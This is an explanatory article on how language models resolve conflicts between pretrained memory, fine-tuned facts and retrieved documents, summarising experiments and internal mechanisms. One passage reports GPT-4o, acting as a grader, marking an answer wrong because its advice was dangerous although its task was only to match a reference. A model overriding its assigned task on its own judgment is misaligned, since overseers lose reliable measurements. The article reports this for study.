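# When retrieved documents, fine-tuned facts and pretrained memory disagree inside one language model

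## Three places a model's facts come from, and how they come to disagree

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far, and the software running it picks the next token from that distribution. Many companies now use such a model in an internal assistant that answers staff questions about leave, contracts, expenses or the company's products. The facts in an answer can come from the model's original training, from later training on narrower material such as the company's handbook, or from documents that the assistant's software supplies with the question. These sources often agree, but when two of them support different answers to the same question, researchers call this a knowledge conflict.

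### Pretraining

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine its output. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous collection of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The many sentences that name Paris as the capital of France make "Paris" more probable wherever a text calls for that capital, but no step stores the fact as a separate record. A model's parametric memory is the set of facts it can produce from its weights alone, without a supplied document. Its pretrained memory is the part of this learned in pretraining.

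Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a small network on biographies of invented people and tracked how it learned the facts in them. The network first learned which birthplaces and employers are common overall. Its score then plateaued, for longer when the biographies covered more people, and it began to connect particular people with particular facts only after the plateau. The circuit for recalling facts formed during the plateau. In this circuit, an early attention layer (attention layers move information between positions in the text) gathers the pieces of a name at the name's last token. Feed-forward layers, which work on one position at a time, then act roughly as a lookup table from the name to what the training text contained about the person, and a late attention layer selects the attribute needed to complete the sentence.

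Repetition strongly affects how well a model recalls a fact from pretraining. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, mixed 2,048 invented facts, such as that "Arqous" is a spice from celery stalks, into the pretraining text of models with 360 million weights. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose steeply over the first 300 or so exposures to a fact and levelled off near 1,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that frequency in the training text also strongly predicts recall of real facts. Pretrained memory is therefore good for facts that public text repeats but poor for rare ones. It holds nothing about a rule that appeared only on a company's intranet, though the model may well supply a plausible rule from other companies' handbooks.

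Pretrained memory also stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a cutoff of June 2026 for that model, which the company released on September 1, 2026. The same page gives February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model then still on sale, so a company that chose it for the price got a model whose training data ended about a year and a half earlier.

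A model's published cutoff is only a rough guide to how recent its knowledge is. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model for which OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024, and found that its reliable knowledge ended in September 2023. When it was asked for its cutoff directly, the model's answer was September 2021. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo2 models on 18 regularly changing facts and found that the same model could be current on one fact and years behind on another.

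A model can know that a fact has changed and still give the old answer. On July 1, 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. For *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models which province various old addresses now belong to. At least 20 models knew of the reform, meaning they got at least half the answers right when the question mentioned it. Yet 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of plainly worded questions. Adding a date to the question raised that share, in the best case to 100%. Without any such cue, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most models but still got only 41 of 80 right. A likely reason for the outdated answers is that far more text uses the old map than the new one.

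### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller, narrower set of texts, adjusting its weights in the same way as pretraining. A company might fine-tune a model on its handbook, product manuals or past support conversations. A fact that enters the weights this way is a fine-tuned fact. Fine-tuning is attractive because the model can then answer from private material without looking anything up, and it also learns the company's style and vocabulary.

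A model cannot always retrieve a fact it was trained on, though. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave two copies of a small model identical training on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both copies could complete that sentence almost perfectly. When the prompt was a list entry, "- Capital of X:", one copy succeeded for 97.7% of the facts and the other for none. The copies differed only in their earlier training. The successful one had already seen other facts in several forms, including questions and short labels, while the other had seen only statements. So a company that tests its fine-tuned model with sentences from the handbook may overestimate how well it will answer employees, who will phrase their questions differently.

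Fine-tuning a model on new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it previously got right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on a mix of new facts and facts the models already got right. As the models learned the new facts, their accuracy on other facts they had previously got right fell by about 15 percentage points. Training without the new facts caused no such fall. The damage depended on how closely the new facts resembled old ones. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena lies in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Replacing the invented names with random identifier codes almost eliminated the harm, even with a million new facts. A modified training method that keeps the model close to its earlier outputs reduced the drop in accuracy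 to about 2 points.

None of these experiments used company policies. But a handbook's vocabulary (deadlines, receipts, managers' approval) overlaps heavily with what the model learned in pretraining, and Kaplan and colleagues saw interference under that condition. Ordinary fine-tuning also isn't designed to delete the old answer, so the model may still give it when a question is worded in a way the new training didn't cover.

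A fine-tuned fact is outdated as soon as the company changes the rule. Editing the handbook doesn't change the model's weights. Only another round of training can update them, and it carries the same risks as the first.

### Retrieval

The context is all the text the model receives when it answers a question: the operator's instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, and the results of any tools the assistant has called. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, fills part of the context by searching a document collection. *Seeing through the Conflict* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues for the method. In a typical system, software splits the documents into passages and indexes them in advance. When a question arrives, the software finds the few passages closest to it in wording or meaning and pastes them into the context. Answering with these passages in context does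 not change the model's weights, so the next conversation starts without them unless the software supplies them again.

Retrieval suits facts that are private, recent or likely to change. If the finance department replaces a file in the morning, the assistant can use the new version that afternoon. People can also read and check the retrieved passage, which they can't do with the model's weights.

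A document collection also goes stale, but it does so by accumulating old versions. Last year's handbook stays in a shared folder next to this year's, an old slide deck repeats a rule that no longer applies, and a search that ranks passages by their similarity to the question doesn't account for which version is in force. Phan and Nguyen report the same problem with Vietnamese addresses, where retrieval stores contain documents from both before and after the reform. Some documents contain errors, and attackers plant others that are deliberately false.

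### One stream of words

The weights and the context together produce one probability distribution for each token, so the answer doesn't show whether a number such as "45" came from a document in the prompt or from training two years ago. Phan and Nguyen point out that an answer with only the old province doesn't show the user that it is out of date. A link or citation beside the answer helps less than it seems to, since the model may have generated it in the same way as the rest, or the software may have attached it only because the search returned that file.

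Researchers have methods for tracing an output back to training examples or to groups of neurons. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, says these methods need a lot of computation and full access to the weights, which customers of a commercial model do not have. When her group compared the two kinds of tracing, they gave different explanations of the same predictions.

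### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, a survey by Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), provides the standard classification. It sorts conflicts by where the disagreeing sources are located, and illustrates all of them with the question "Which team has won the most football World Cups?"

In a context-memory conflict, the context contradicts the model's parametric memory. For example, a retrieved page might give the answer as Germany when the model would answer Brazil from its weights alone. Most research has studied this kind of conflict, and the results depend heavily on the test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) contrasts one study in which models answered from memory in 47% of cases with another in which they followed the document in 96%.

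In an inter-context conflict, two pieces of the context contradict each other, as when one retrieved page names Germany and the next names Brazil. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides these conflicts into six types, including misinformation and temporal conflict, which is probably the most familiar type in a company's files.

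An intra-memory conflict is a disagreement within the model's own weights. The model answers "Brazil" to one wording of the question and "Italy" to another, with no document involved. Xu and colleagues trace such conflicts mainly to inconsistent training text, and cite a measurement in which GPT-4 was inconsistent on 13% of commonsense questions. A model's answers can also differ between languages, because a fact learned in one may transfer poorly to another. In a 360-million-weight English–Arabic model trained by Gaber and colleagues, seeing a fact once in one language counted for about 0.9% as much toward recall in the other as seeing it once in that other language. In a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was still only 5.9%.

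The survey has no separate category for fine-tuned facts and does not need one, because they are stored in the weights, as pretrained facts are. A fine-tuned fact that contradicts pretrained memory creates an intra-memory conflict, and one that contradicts a retrieved document creates a context-memory conflict. The same fact can create both conflicts at once. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) deliberately creates intra-memory conflicts by fine-tuning models such as GPT-2 XL on invented biographies that contradict each other. The difference between fine-tuned and pretrained facts still matters to a company, because it chose the handbook used for fine-tuning but had no say over the pretraining data.

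Xu and colleagues warn that a document may contradict memory because the world has changed since the training cutoff, in which case the document is usually right, or because the document contains misinformation, in which case memory may be right. A model that always prefers the same source will fail in one of these situations.

### An invented example: the travel-expenses deadline

Suppose an employee comes back from a business trip and asks her company's assistant how many days she has to claim her travel expenses. The assistant could give any of three answers.

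| Source | Answer | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained memory | 30 days | A limit that is common in public handbooks |
| Fine-tuned fact | 60 days | Last year's company handbook, on which the company fine-tuned the model |
| Retrieved document | 45 days | The current policy, from the company's files |

The 30 and the 60 form an intra-memory conflict, and without a document, the wording of her question could determine which one the model gives. The retrieved 45 is in a context-memory conflict with both. If the search also returns last year's handbook, the 60 appears in the context too, which adds an inter-context conflict, but she still sees only one number.

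### Truth and authority

A disagreement between sources raises two questions: which answer is true, and which source has the authority to settle the matter. These are clearly separate for the World Cup, because match results determine who has won most often and no document can change them. An expenses deadline is different because the company creates it by adopting a policy. If pretrained memory had produced 45, the answer would have been true, but pretrained memory would still have had no authority to settle the deadline.

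The correct answer also depends on the date. Augenstein separates static facts from temporal ones, which change over time, and from disputable ones, which vary with point of view. The deadline is a temporal fact. Sixty days was correct last year, and it may still be correct for a trip the employee took before the rule changed, if the new policy has no provision for earlier trips.

Even when an authority creates a fact, the official documents that report it can be wrong. Legal resolutions define Vietnam's new administrative map, and the national statistics office publishes an official table that converts old units to new ones. Phan and Nguyen checked that table against a separate source and used the resolutions to settle disagreements. Among more than 10,000 pairs, they found three wrong codes and one missing entry. Similarly, a company's intranet page can be official and still misstate the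 policy that the board signed.

A document's authority is also limited to certain subjects. The travel policy sets the deadline for the employee to file her claim. If the policy also mentions the euro's exchange rate on the day of her trip, that figure is only evidence, and a bank's records could show that it is false.

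## What models do when a document contradicts what they know

Whether the employee in the expenses example reads 45 days or 30 depends on how the model handles a context-memory conflict. Researchers have measured this since 2021 with variants of one experiment. Recent models nearly always follow a single document that contradicts their memory, but changing the conversation, the instruction or the wording of the question can make them almost never follow it.

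### The standard experiment

The experimenter first asks the model a question with no document in the context. The reply, called the closed-book answer, is taken as what the model knows. For example, the model answers Warsaw when asked for the capital of Poland. The experimenter then prepares a passage that gives a different answer, such as London, either by changing a name in an existing text or by having a language model write a new text. The experimenter asks the same question again with the passage in the context, repeats this for hundreds or thousands of questions, and counts how many of the second replies match the closed-book answer, the passage or neither.

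The context-following rate is the share of all these cases in which the model gives the passage's answer. Older papers usually report a memorization ratio, which leaves out the replies that match neither:

memorization ratio = memory answers ÷ (memory answers + passage answers)

If 100 conflicts produce 40 memory answers, 50 passage answers and 10 others, the context-following rate is 50% and the memorization ratio is 44%.

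Neither number measures accuracy. The passage in these experiments is usually false, so a model with a high context-following rate is mostly repeating errors. The same behavior would be right if the passage were a company's current travel policy. The model's closed-book answer can also be false or a guess, in which case the experiment shows little about how the model treats facts it knows.

### Edited passages and fluent ones

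The two best-known early results seem to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned T5 to answer questions from a retrieved passage. They changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" in a passage about the First World War, so that the United States declared war on Taiwan. When they asked whom the US had fought, the model still answered Germany. Among the questions each model had answered correctly with the unedited passage, one trained on general questions still gave the original answer after the edit up to 20% of the time, and one trained on news questions up to 75%.

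This work is the source of the 47% figure for answers from memory in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. The 96% figure for following the document comes from *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), by Xie, Zhang and colleagues.

Xie and colleagues asked each model for its closed-book answer and for background that supported it. They then had ChatGPT write a fluent passage supporting a different answer. They dropped a question if either text failed to support its answer, or if the model changed its answer when given its own background text. The 96% figure is for ChatGPT, whose memorization ratio was 3.7% when all the evidence contradicted its answer, compared with 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2.

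They also tested the same models with the older method of swapping names, and the models mostly kept their own answers. A clumsy edit leaves clues that point back to the original answer. In one example, a sentence named London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C. Since the models and the type of question were the same, the quality of the passage explains much of the gap between the two papers.

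Training explains some of the rest. In one of Longpre and colleagues' tests, the memorization ratio was 27% for questions whose answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data and 1.5% for the others, so much of the apparent reliance on memory came from fine-tuned facts. For *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), Chen, Zhang and Choi trained a similar system with many passages per question instead of one. Its ratio stayed below 3.6% on one question set and 8.5% on another.

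These results come from older models. T5 predates chat assistants, and Xie and colleagues used the March 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One of their findings is still relevant because company files often contain documents that contradict each other. When they supplied one passage supporting the model's own answer and one against it, GPT-4 kept its answer 65% of the time. With one passage in favor and two against, it kept its answer half the time. The order of the passages hardly affected GPT-4, but PaLM 2 kept its answer in 39% of cases when the supporting passage came first and in 72% when it came last. If newer models behave similarly, an old handbook in the search results is more harmful when the model was also fine-tuned on it, because the retrieved text and the model's memory then both support the old policy over the current one.

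### One document, three situations

*Three Regimes*, published in May 2026 by independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, argues that earlier papers disagreed partly because they had tested models in different situations. He tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, such as who directed a given film. For each question, he drew a wrong answer of the right type and stated it confidently in one sentence. One such sentence was "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter," where the model's own answer was Gus Trikonis.

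In the simplest condition, the model received this sentence and then the question. In another, it first answered the question without a document, then received the false sentence in the next message, with its own answer still in the conversation. A third test used 100 of the questions and told the model which source to use. The table gives the context-following rate in percent. Obscure and well-known facts are the bottom and top thirds by Wikipedia page views.

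| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Same, obscure facts | Same, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

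When given only the document, four of the five models followed it almost regardless of how well known the fact was. Popularity began to matter once the model had already given its own answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then gave up its answer on 95% of obscure facts but only 72% of well-known ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed.

The instruction had the largest effect. When told to answer only from the document, all five models followed the false sentence every time. When told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it in fewer than 8% of cases. Gemini dropped to 12%, so its deference to the document in the other conditions was a default that an instruction could override. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick followed the instruction to use their own knowledge much less reliably.

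*Three Regimes* attributes the drop in document-following after the model commits to an answer to the structure of the conversation. Its evidence is a variant that used a single message containing "You said" and the model's earlier answer, in which GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time. But the two prompts also differed in wording. The two-message version introduced the false sentence with "New source disagrees", which by itself might have made the model more careful. The instruction to use its own knowledge has a similar problem, because it came with a warning that the document might contain errors.

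The models also didn't know many of the answers. Their closed-book accuracy ranged from 40% for DeepSeek V3 to 62% for GPT-5.5, so in a good part of the cases where a model followed the context, it replaced one wrong answer with another. Some of the randomly drawn answers were absurd, such as an Assyrian king as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. The paper also has at least one slip. Its discussion gives GPT-5.5's rate on well-known facts as 94.6%, but its results give that figure for obscure facts.

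The larger problem in applying these results to an enterprise assistant is that the prompts bear little resemblance to real ones. They had no system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), and the "document" was one sentence with no title, date or source. The result for a lone document is therefore best read as the models' default behavior, in which a bare, confident statement usually replaces the answer they would otherwise have given.

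### Plausible passages and different tasks

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026), in *Task Matters*, used longer passages and varied both their plausibility and the task. For example, if the model's own answer was that a boulder made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the grooves might be attributed to Mars's gravity in a plausible contradicting passage and to a dance party in an implausible one. The tasks included copying a sentence from the passage, answering only from the passage, and answering only from the model's own knowledge. All the tasks except copying used multiple-choice questions, and the model had to write an explanation before choosing an answer.

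Contradictions barely affected copying, since it requires no judgment about the facts, but they hurt performance on the other tasks in all six models. GPT-5.2, the strongest of the six, was told to use only its own knowledge. It gave the expected answer 89.2% of the time when the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not this ordering.

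This is far worse than GPT-5.5's result in *Three Regimes*, where the same kind of instruction almost eliminated context-following. The two tests used different models and different passages, and a full passage with a believable alternative is harder to ignore than one sentence with a randomly chosen name. Another possible reason is that Sun and colleagues took their plausible contradictions from datasets in which a question has several acceptable answers, each with a real supporting text. GPT-5.2 disobeyed the instruction when it adopted one of these answers, but the answer was often defensible.

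Telling the model to answer only from the passage also failed in part. Under this instruction, GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted its pretrained memory than when the two agreed. *Three Regimes* found that models always followed the instruction, but they only had to repeat a name. An instruction such as "answer only from the documents" therefore helps an assistant most when the answer is a simple fact, and less when the assistant has to draw a conclusion from a policy that is implausible given what the model learned in training.

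### How well the model knows the fact

*Three Regimes* used page views as a stand-in for how often a fact occurs in training text. In *Memory vs. Context*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested the effect of frequency in 31 open-weight models with up to 32 billion weights. Each of the 47,299 prompts in their main test gave a false capital for a country, such as London for Poland, and then asked for that country's capital in a "Q: … A:" format. In 17 of the models, answers came from memory clearly more often for countries that people write about frequently. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. The authors suggest that models trained on very large amounts of text may store even rare capitals firmly, or that their word-frequency list doesn't match Qwen3's training text.

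Larger models kept their memorized answer more often, as Longpre and colleagues had found with T5, though the strength of the trend varied between model families. This is partly because small models have memorized fewer facts. The smaller Pythia models could not name any book's author even without a conflicting document, so they had no memorized answer to keep.

Whether a model's closed-book answer was right is a more direct measure than frequency of how firmly the model holds that answer. In *Three Regimes*, after one message reminding it of its closed-book answer, Llama 4 Maverick followed the false sentence in 83% of cases where that answer had been wrong and 57% of cases where it had been right. The other four models showed no significant difference.

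Counting final answers also misses smaller changes. A passage may cut the probability of "Warsaw" from 99% to 60% without changing the reply. In *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed two scores based on the probabilities of all possible answers. A passage's persuasion score measures how far it moves the model's answer probabilities from their average over many passages. A question's susceptibility score is the average persuasion score of all the passages, so it shows how much the answer depends on what the model reads.

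For a fixed question, let P(a) be the average probability of answer a over the passages, and P(a given c) its probability with passage c in the context:

persuasion(c) = sum over all answers a of P(a given c) × log [P(a given c) ÷ P(a)]

susceptibility = sum over all passages c of P(c) × persuasion(c)

Here P(c) is how often passage c occurs. Suppose two passages are equally common, and one names Warsaw and the other London. A model that always repeats the passage gives each city an average probability of one half, so each passage has a persuasion score of log 2, or one bit, and the susceptibility is also one bit. A model that answers Warsaw with the same probability whatever it reads scores zero on both. The susceptibility score is the mutual information between passage and answer.

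The scores help with questions the model can't answer from memory. These all have a memorization ratio near zero, but the model's answers depend much more on the passage for some than for others, and the susceptibility score can measure this difference. However, neither score distinguishes a shift toward the truth from a shift toward an error.

### Facts that change over time

Documents are most useful for facts that have changed since a model was trained, so ideally models would update most readily on those facts. In tests with DynamicQA, a 2024 dataset from Augenstein's group, contradicting passages instead moved models more easily on static facts than on temporal or disputable ones. The group measured this with a score based on that of Du and colleagues. A fact's changeability predicted resistance better than its popularity did. *Three Regimes* quotes correlations with magnitudes of 0.27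 for changeability over time and 0.10 for popularity. The variety of a model's answers to the same question, a common measure of its uncertainty, had almost no correlation with resistance.

Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect in his own data, using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry as his measure of change. He found none once he had accounted for popularity. But his questions were a poor test of the idea, because a film's director doesn't change no matter how often volunteers edit the film's entry.

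*When Facts Change* (Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar, 2026) studied facts that had really changed. Its benchmark, WikiRecentChanges, combines recently updated facts from Wikidata with stable ones. Models often mentioned the passage of time in their reasoning about the updated facts and almost never did so for the stable ones. They could therefore partly distinguish facts that were likely to change, but this rarely affected their final answers. Instructing models to consider whether a fact could change made them write about change more often but didn't make them more accurate. Smaller models usually failed to detect the conflict, while larger ones detected it but didn't use their own assessment when answering.

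Many models showed a similar gap in the Vietnamese address test, which used no documents. They knew about the reform but still gave the old province. So even when an assistant's reasoning includes a sensible remark about outdated information, its answer may still be out of date.

### The wording of the question

The way a prompt asks for the answer can reverse the result, even when the false statement stays the same. Fouilhé and colleagues compared five wordings. When the prompt stated a false capital and then used the "Q: … A:" form, Qwen3-14B never gave the capital it remembered. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is", or the equivalent for another country, it gave the remembered capital 95% of the time. For Qwen3-32B, the share rose from 2% to 95%. For the older GPT-2 models, it changed by at most 16 percentage points.

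A fluent passage of about 120 tokens supporting the false capital increased context-following in all 31 models, consistent with Xie and colleagues' findings. Irrelevant text also had large effects, but the direction varied by model. Placing 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised context-following from 29% to 93% in one Pythia model, but lowered it by 28 points in one Qwen3 model and 39 points in a Ministral model. Repetition had a more predictable effect. Stating the false capital twice was enough to bring every Pythia model to at least 85%.

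These swings are probably larger than users of a chat assistant would see. Fouilhé and colleagues gave every model raw text to continue, without the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply, and they read only the first ten tokens of each continuation. "Of course" is also an unusual start, since it suggests that what follows is common knowledge. Even so, wording alone changed the result by 95 points, so it is hard to treat any single percentage as a property of a model.

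Tests with invented conflicts can also overstate how often models reject documents. Augenstein describes a comparison of such datasets with real web documents her group collected for checking claims. The real documents rarely conflicted directly with the model's memory, and models rejected them less often than the artificial tests suggested. Models made more use of text that closely resembled the question and of assertive, direct writing such as fact-checking articles, and they were less faithful to long documents. A company that wants to know how its assistant behaves should therefore test it with its own files and its employees' questions.

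### When the user also claims to know the answer

An employee might write, "I think I have 90 days to claim my expenses, is that right?" The context then contains the user's claim as well as the document. Most earlier work, including ClashEval (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), compared memory with one outside source at a time. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended ClashEval's framework to include both the user's claim and the document.

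One study tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on multiple-choice questions about common sense and arithmetic. Before each question, the prompt could contain a claim from a user, a claim from a document, both or neither, and each claim could be right or wrong. User and document claims had matching wording, so only the stated source differed.

Documents influenced the models modestly more than users did on average, though some models favored the user. In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set, a correct claim raised the odds of a right answer more when it came from a document than from a user. The difference almost disappeared when the claims were written to fit the question's details rather than simply stating an answer. An employee who convincingly explains why she has 90 days may therefore influence the model about as much as the policy does.

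Most of the models were poor at telling correct claims from incorrect ones. When a model's own answer was wrong and an outside claim was right, it accepted the correction in 78% to 90% of cases on average, depending on the source and the question set. But when its own answer was right and the claim was wrong, it kept its answer in only 31% to 41% of cases. On this measure, too, models resisted claims from users a little more than claims from documents.

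When the user and the document contradicted each other, their effects largely cancelled out, leaving the model's confidence in the right answer close to what it was without either. That is reasonable for an arithmetic problem, which the model can work out itself, but it would be bad for the expenses deadline. The user's mistaken claim would cancel out the policy, and the model would return to the 30 days it learned in pretraining.

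The experiment doesn't show whether this would happen, because one of the two sources was right in every conflict case. It never gave a model three different answers, such as 30 from memory, 45 from the policy and 90 from the user. The claims were also short and artificial, and GPT-4o, the strongest model in the test, is now old.

### When a model grades the answers

Many researchers and companies use a language model as a judge to grade free-text answers. The judge receives the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and decides whether the two answers match. But the reference answer may contradict the judge's own parametric memory.

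Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested 13 judges by replacing correct reference answers with wrong ones. For example, they changed the reference answer to a question about a goalkeeper from Gianluigi Buffon to Jens Lehmann. The judge's instructions defined a correct answer as one that matches the reference, so the judge should have accepted Lehmann and rejected Buffon. For every question, the judge graded one answer that matched the reference and one that did not.

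GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers to science questions correctly when given the original references, but only 49.8% when given randomly chosen wrong ones. The most common mistake was rejecting an answer that matched the reference. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%. Accuracy fell less when the false reference was plausible.

To check that memory was the cause, Lee and colleagues also tested wrong references that matched the judge's own mistaken memory. The loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges could follow the grading instructions when the reference agreed with their memory. The judges also overruled references less often on fast-changing facts than on stable ones, the reverse of the pattern in DynamicQA. Lee and colleagues suggest that the judges' memories of fast-changing facts are weaker.

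Lee and colleagues conclude that more capable judges don't solve the problem, and the Qwen models did not improve steadily with size. But in the same study, GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Qwen-3-30B lost 49 points on the science questions, while its version that reasons before answering lost only 14. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step, however, made its results on those questions worse, while a more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the loss from 49 points to 34.

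Sun and colleagues encountered the problem when they used GPT-4o as a judge. On 50 examples, it agreed with human graders less than the humans agreed with each other. In one case, the question was whether a person can treat a toothache at home, and the reference answer was "Yes". The graded answer repeated the passage, which said yes but also recommended motor oil and sandpaper. GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was dangerous. Its task was only to compare the answer with the reference, though most people would share the objection. Sun and colleagues switched most of their tests to multiple-choice questions so that they wouldn't need a judge.

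Such a judge distorts the measurements this research depends on. If a model correctly follows a document that contradicts common knowledge, the judge may mark it wrong, making the model seem to ignore documents more often than it does. A company faces the same risk when it tests its assistant against an unusual policy, because a judge that has learned 30 days as the usual figure may reject the correct answer of 45. The company can check for this beforehand by giving the judge answers that match deliberately altered references and counting how many it rejects.

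## How the choice between memory and document is made inside the network

A model with fixed weights can follow either its memory or a document, depending on how the question is worded. Researchers have studied how this happens in open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can read and alter. In the cases they traced, both answers were present in the network at once, and the later layers determined which one the model gave.

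### The parts that matter

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token in its input, 768 of them in the smallest GPT-2 model and 4,096 in Pythia-6.9B. This list is the residual stream at that token. Each layer of the network adds two contributions to it:

stream after the layer = stream before it + attention output + feed-forward output

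Several attention heads work in parallel to produce the attention output. Each head gives the earlier tokens different weights and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position. Some heads copy earlier text. When a phrase recurs, they find the word that followed it the first time and make that word more probable. Feed-forward layers add stored associations, so the residual stream at "France" soon holds numbers connected with Paris.

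After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, based on the stream at the final position. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities:

P(a) ÷ P(b) = e^(logit of a − logit of b)

Because the stream is a sum, researchers can score the output of a single layer or head in the same way to see which answer's score it raised or lowered. These readings are less reliable in the early layers.

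### One question, two candidate answers

Suppose the assistant's prompt contains the policy sentence "The deadline for travel expenses is 45 days", followed by the employee's question and the start of a reply, "You have". The next token will be a number. Assume for now that nobody has fine-tuned the model on the handbook, so its memory favors 30.

Nobody has traced this exact question, but Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, traced similar ones about capital cities through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They switched off parts of the network and measured how the answer's probability changed. If the model handles the expenses question the same way, the early feed-forward layers first add associations to the stream at "travel expenses", including the usual 30-day limit. The stream at "45" holds the policy's number, and neither number has reached the end of the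 prompt yet.

Attention then carries the question to the final position, first what it asks for (a deadline) and then what it is about (travel expenses). In later layers, some heads copy "45" from the policy sentence while others extract "30" from the residual stream at "travel expenses", and both add their output to the stream at the final position. If "45" ends with a logit of 15 and "30" with 14, "45" is about 2.7 times as probable. Raising the logit for "30" by 2 would reverse that ratio.

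The timing is similar across models. Fouilhé and colleagues read out both candidate capitals after every layer in their 31 models, and the two separated clearly only in the second half of each network.

Jin and colleagues also gave GPT-2 XL two statements, one naming the true capital and the other a false one. The model chose the true capital 97.6% of the time, but it now copied the name from the true statement instead of recalling it. An old handbook in the search results could likewise let the model copy the outdated number instead of recalling it.

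### Memory heads and context heads

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) was the first attempt to find the responsible heads, and Fouilhé and colleagues later repeated the study. Yu and colleagues scored each of Pythia-1.4b's 384 attention heads on 200 prompts like "capital of Poland is London". They found some heads that consistently favored the remembered city (memory heads) and others that favored the city in the prompt (in-context heads, which later papers call context heads).

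They then multiplied the output of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7, which reversed its effect. Across all 62,992 prompts, the share of answers that followed the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share from memory fell from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the same head raised the share from memory only to 50%.

This head's weights mostly promoted geographical words, and it did not act as a general switch between memory and context. When Yu and colleagues made the same change on a dataset of more varied facts, the model gave both the memorized answer and the answer from the context less often, and it produced more invalid answers.

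Jin and colleagues looked for groups of heads instead. For each head, they measured how the answer changed when only that head received its input from a prompt with the false city blanked out. Their method, PH3, then sets the output of the highest-scoring memory heads or context heads to zero. On the capitals task, averaged over eight models with up to 13 billion weights, zeroing context heads raised the use of memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, and zeroing memory heads raised the use of the context from 50.3% to 88.8%. By comparison, instructing GPT-2 XL to use its memory reduced the share of answers that came from memory from 59% to 13%. Jin and colleagues did not test whether removing these heads impaired the models in other ways.

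### Recall that works by blocking the copy

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, found that the most influential "memory heads" in GPT-2 small do not fetch the remembered fact, as their name suggests. They used 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", and GPT-2 answered with the false word in 96% of them.

Two attention heads near the end of the network supplied about 70% of the total push toward the true answer, "Apple". Both attended mostly to the false word, "Google", and lowered its logit without particularly raising that of "Apple". When Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false word by five, the share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised it from 30% to 50%.

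Feed-forward layers influenced this competition less than attention did. They may still matter in longer texts, since *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites research in which they overwrote the document's content with remembered facts.

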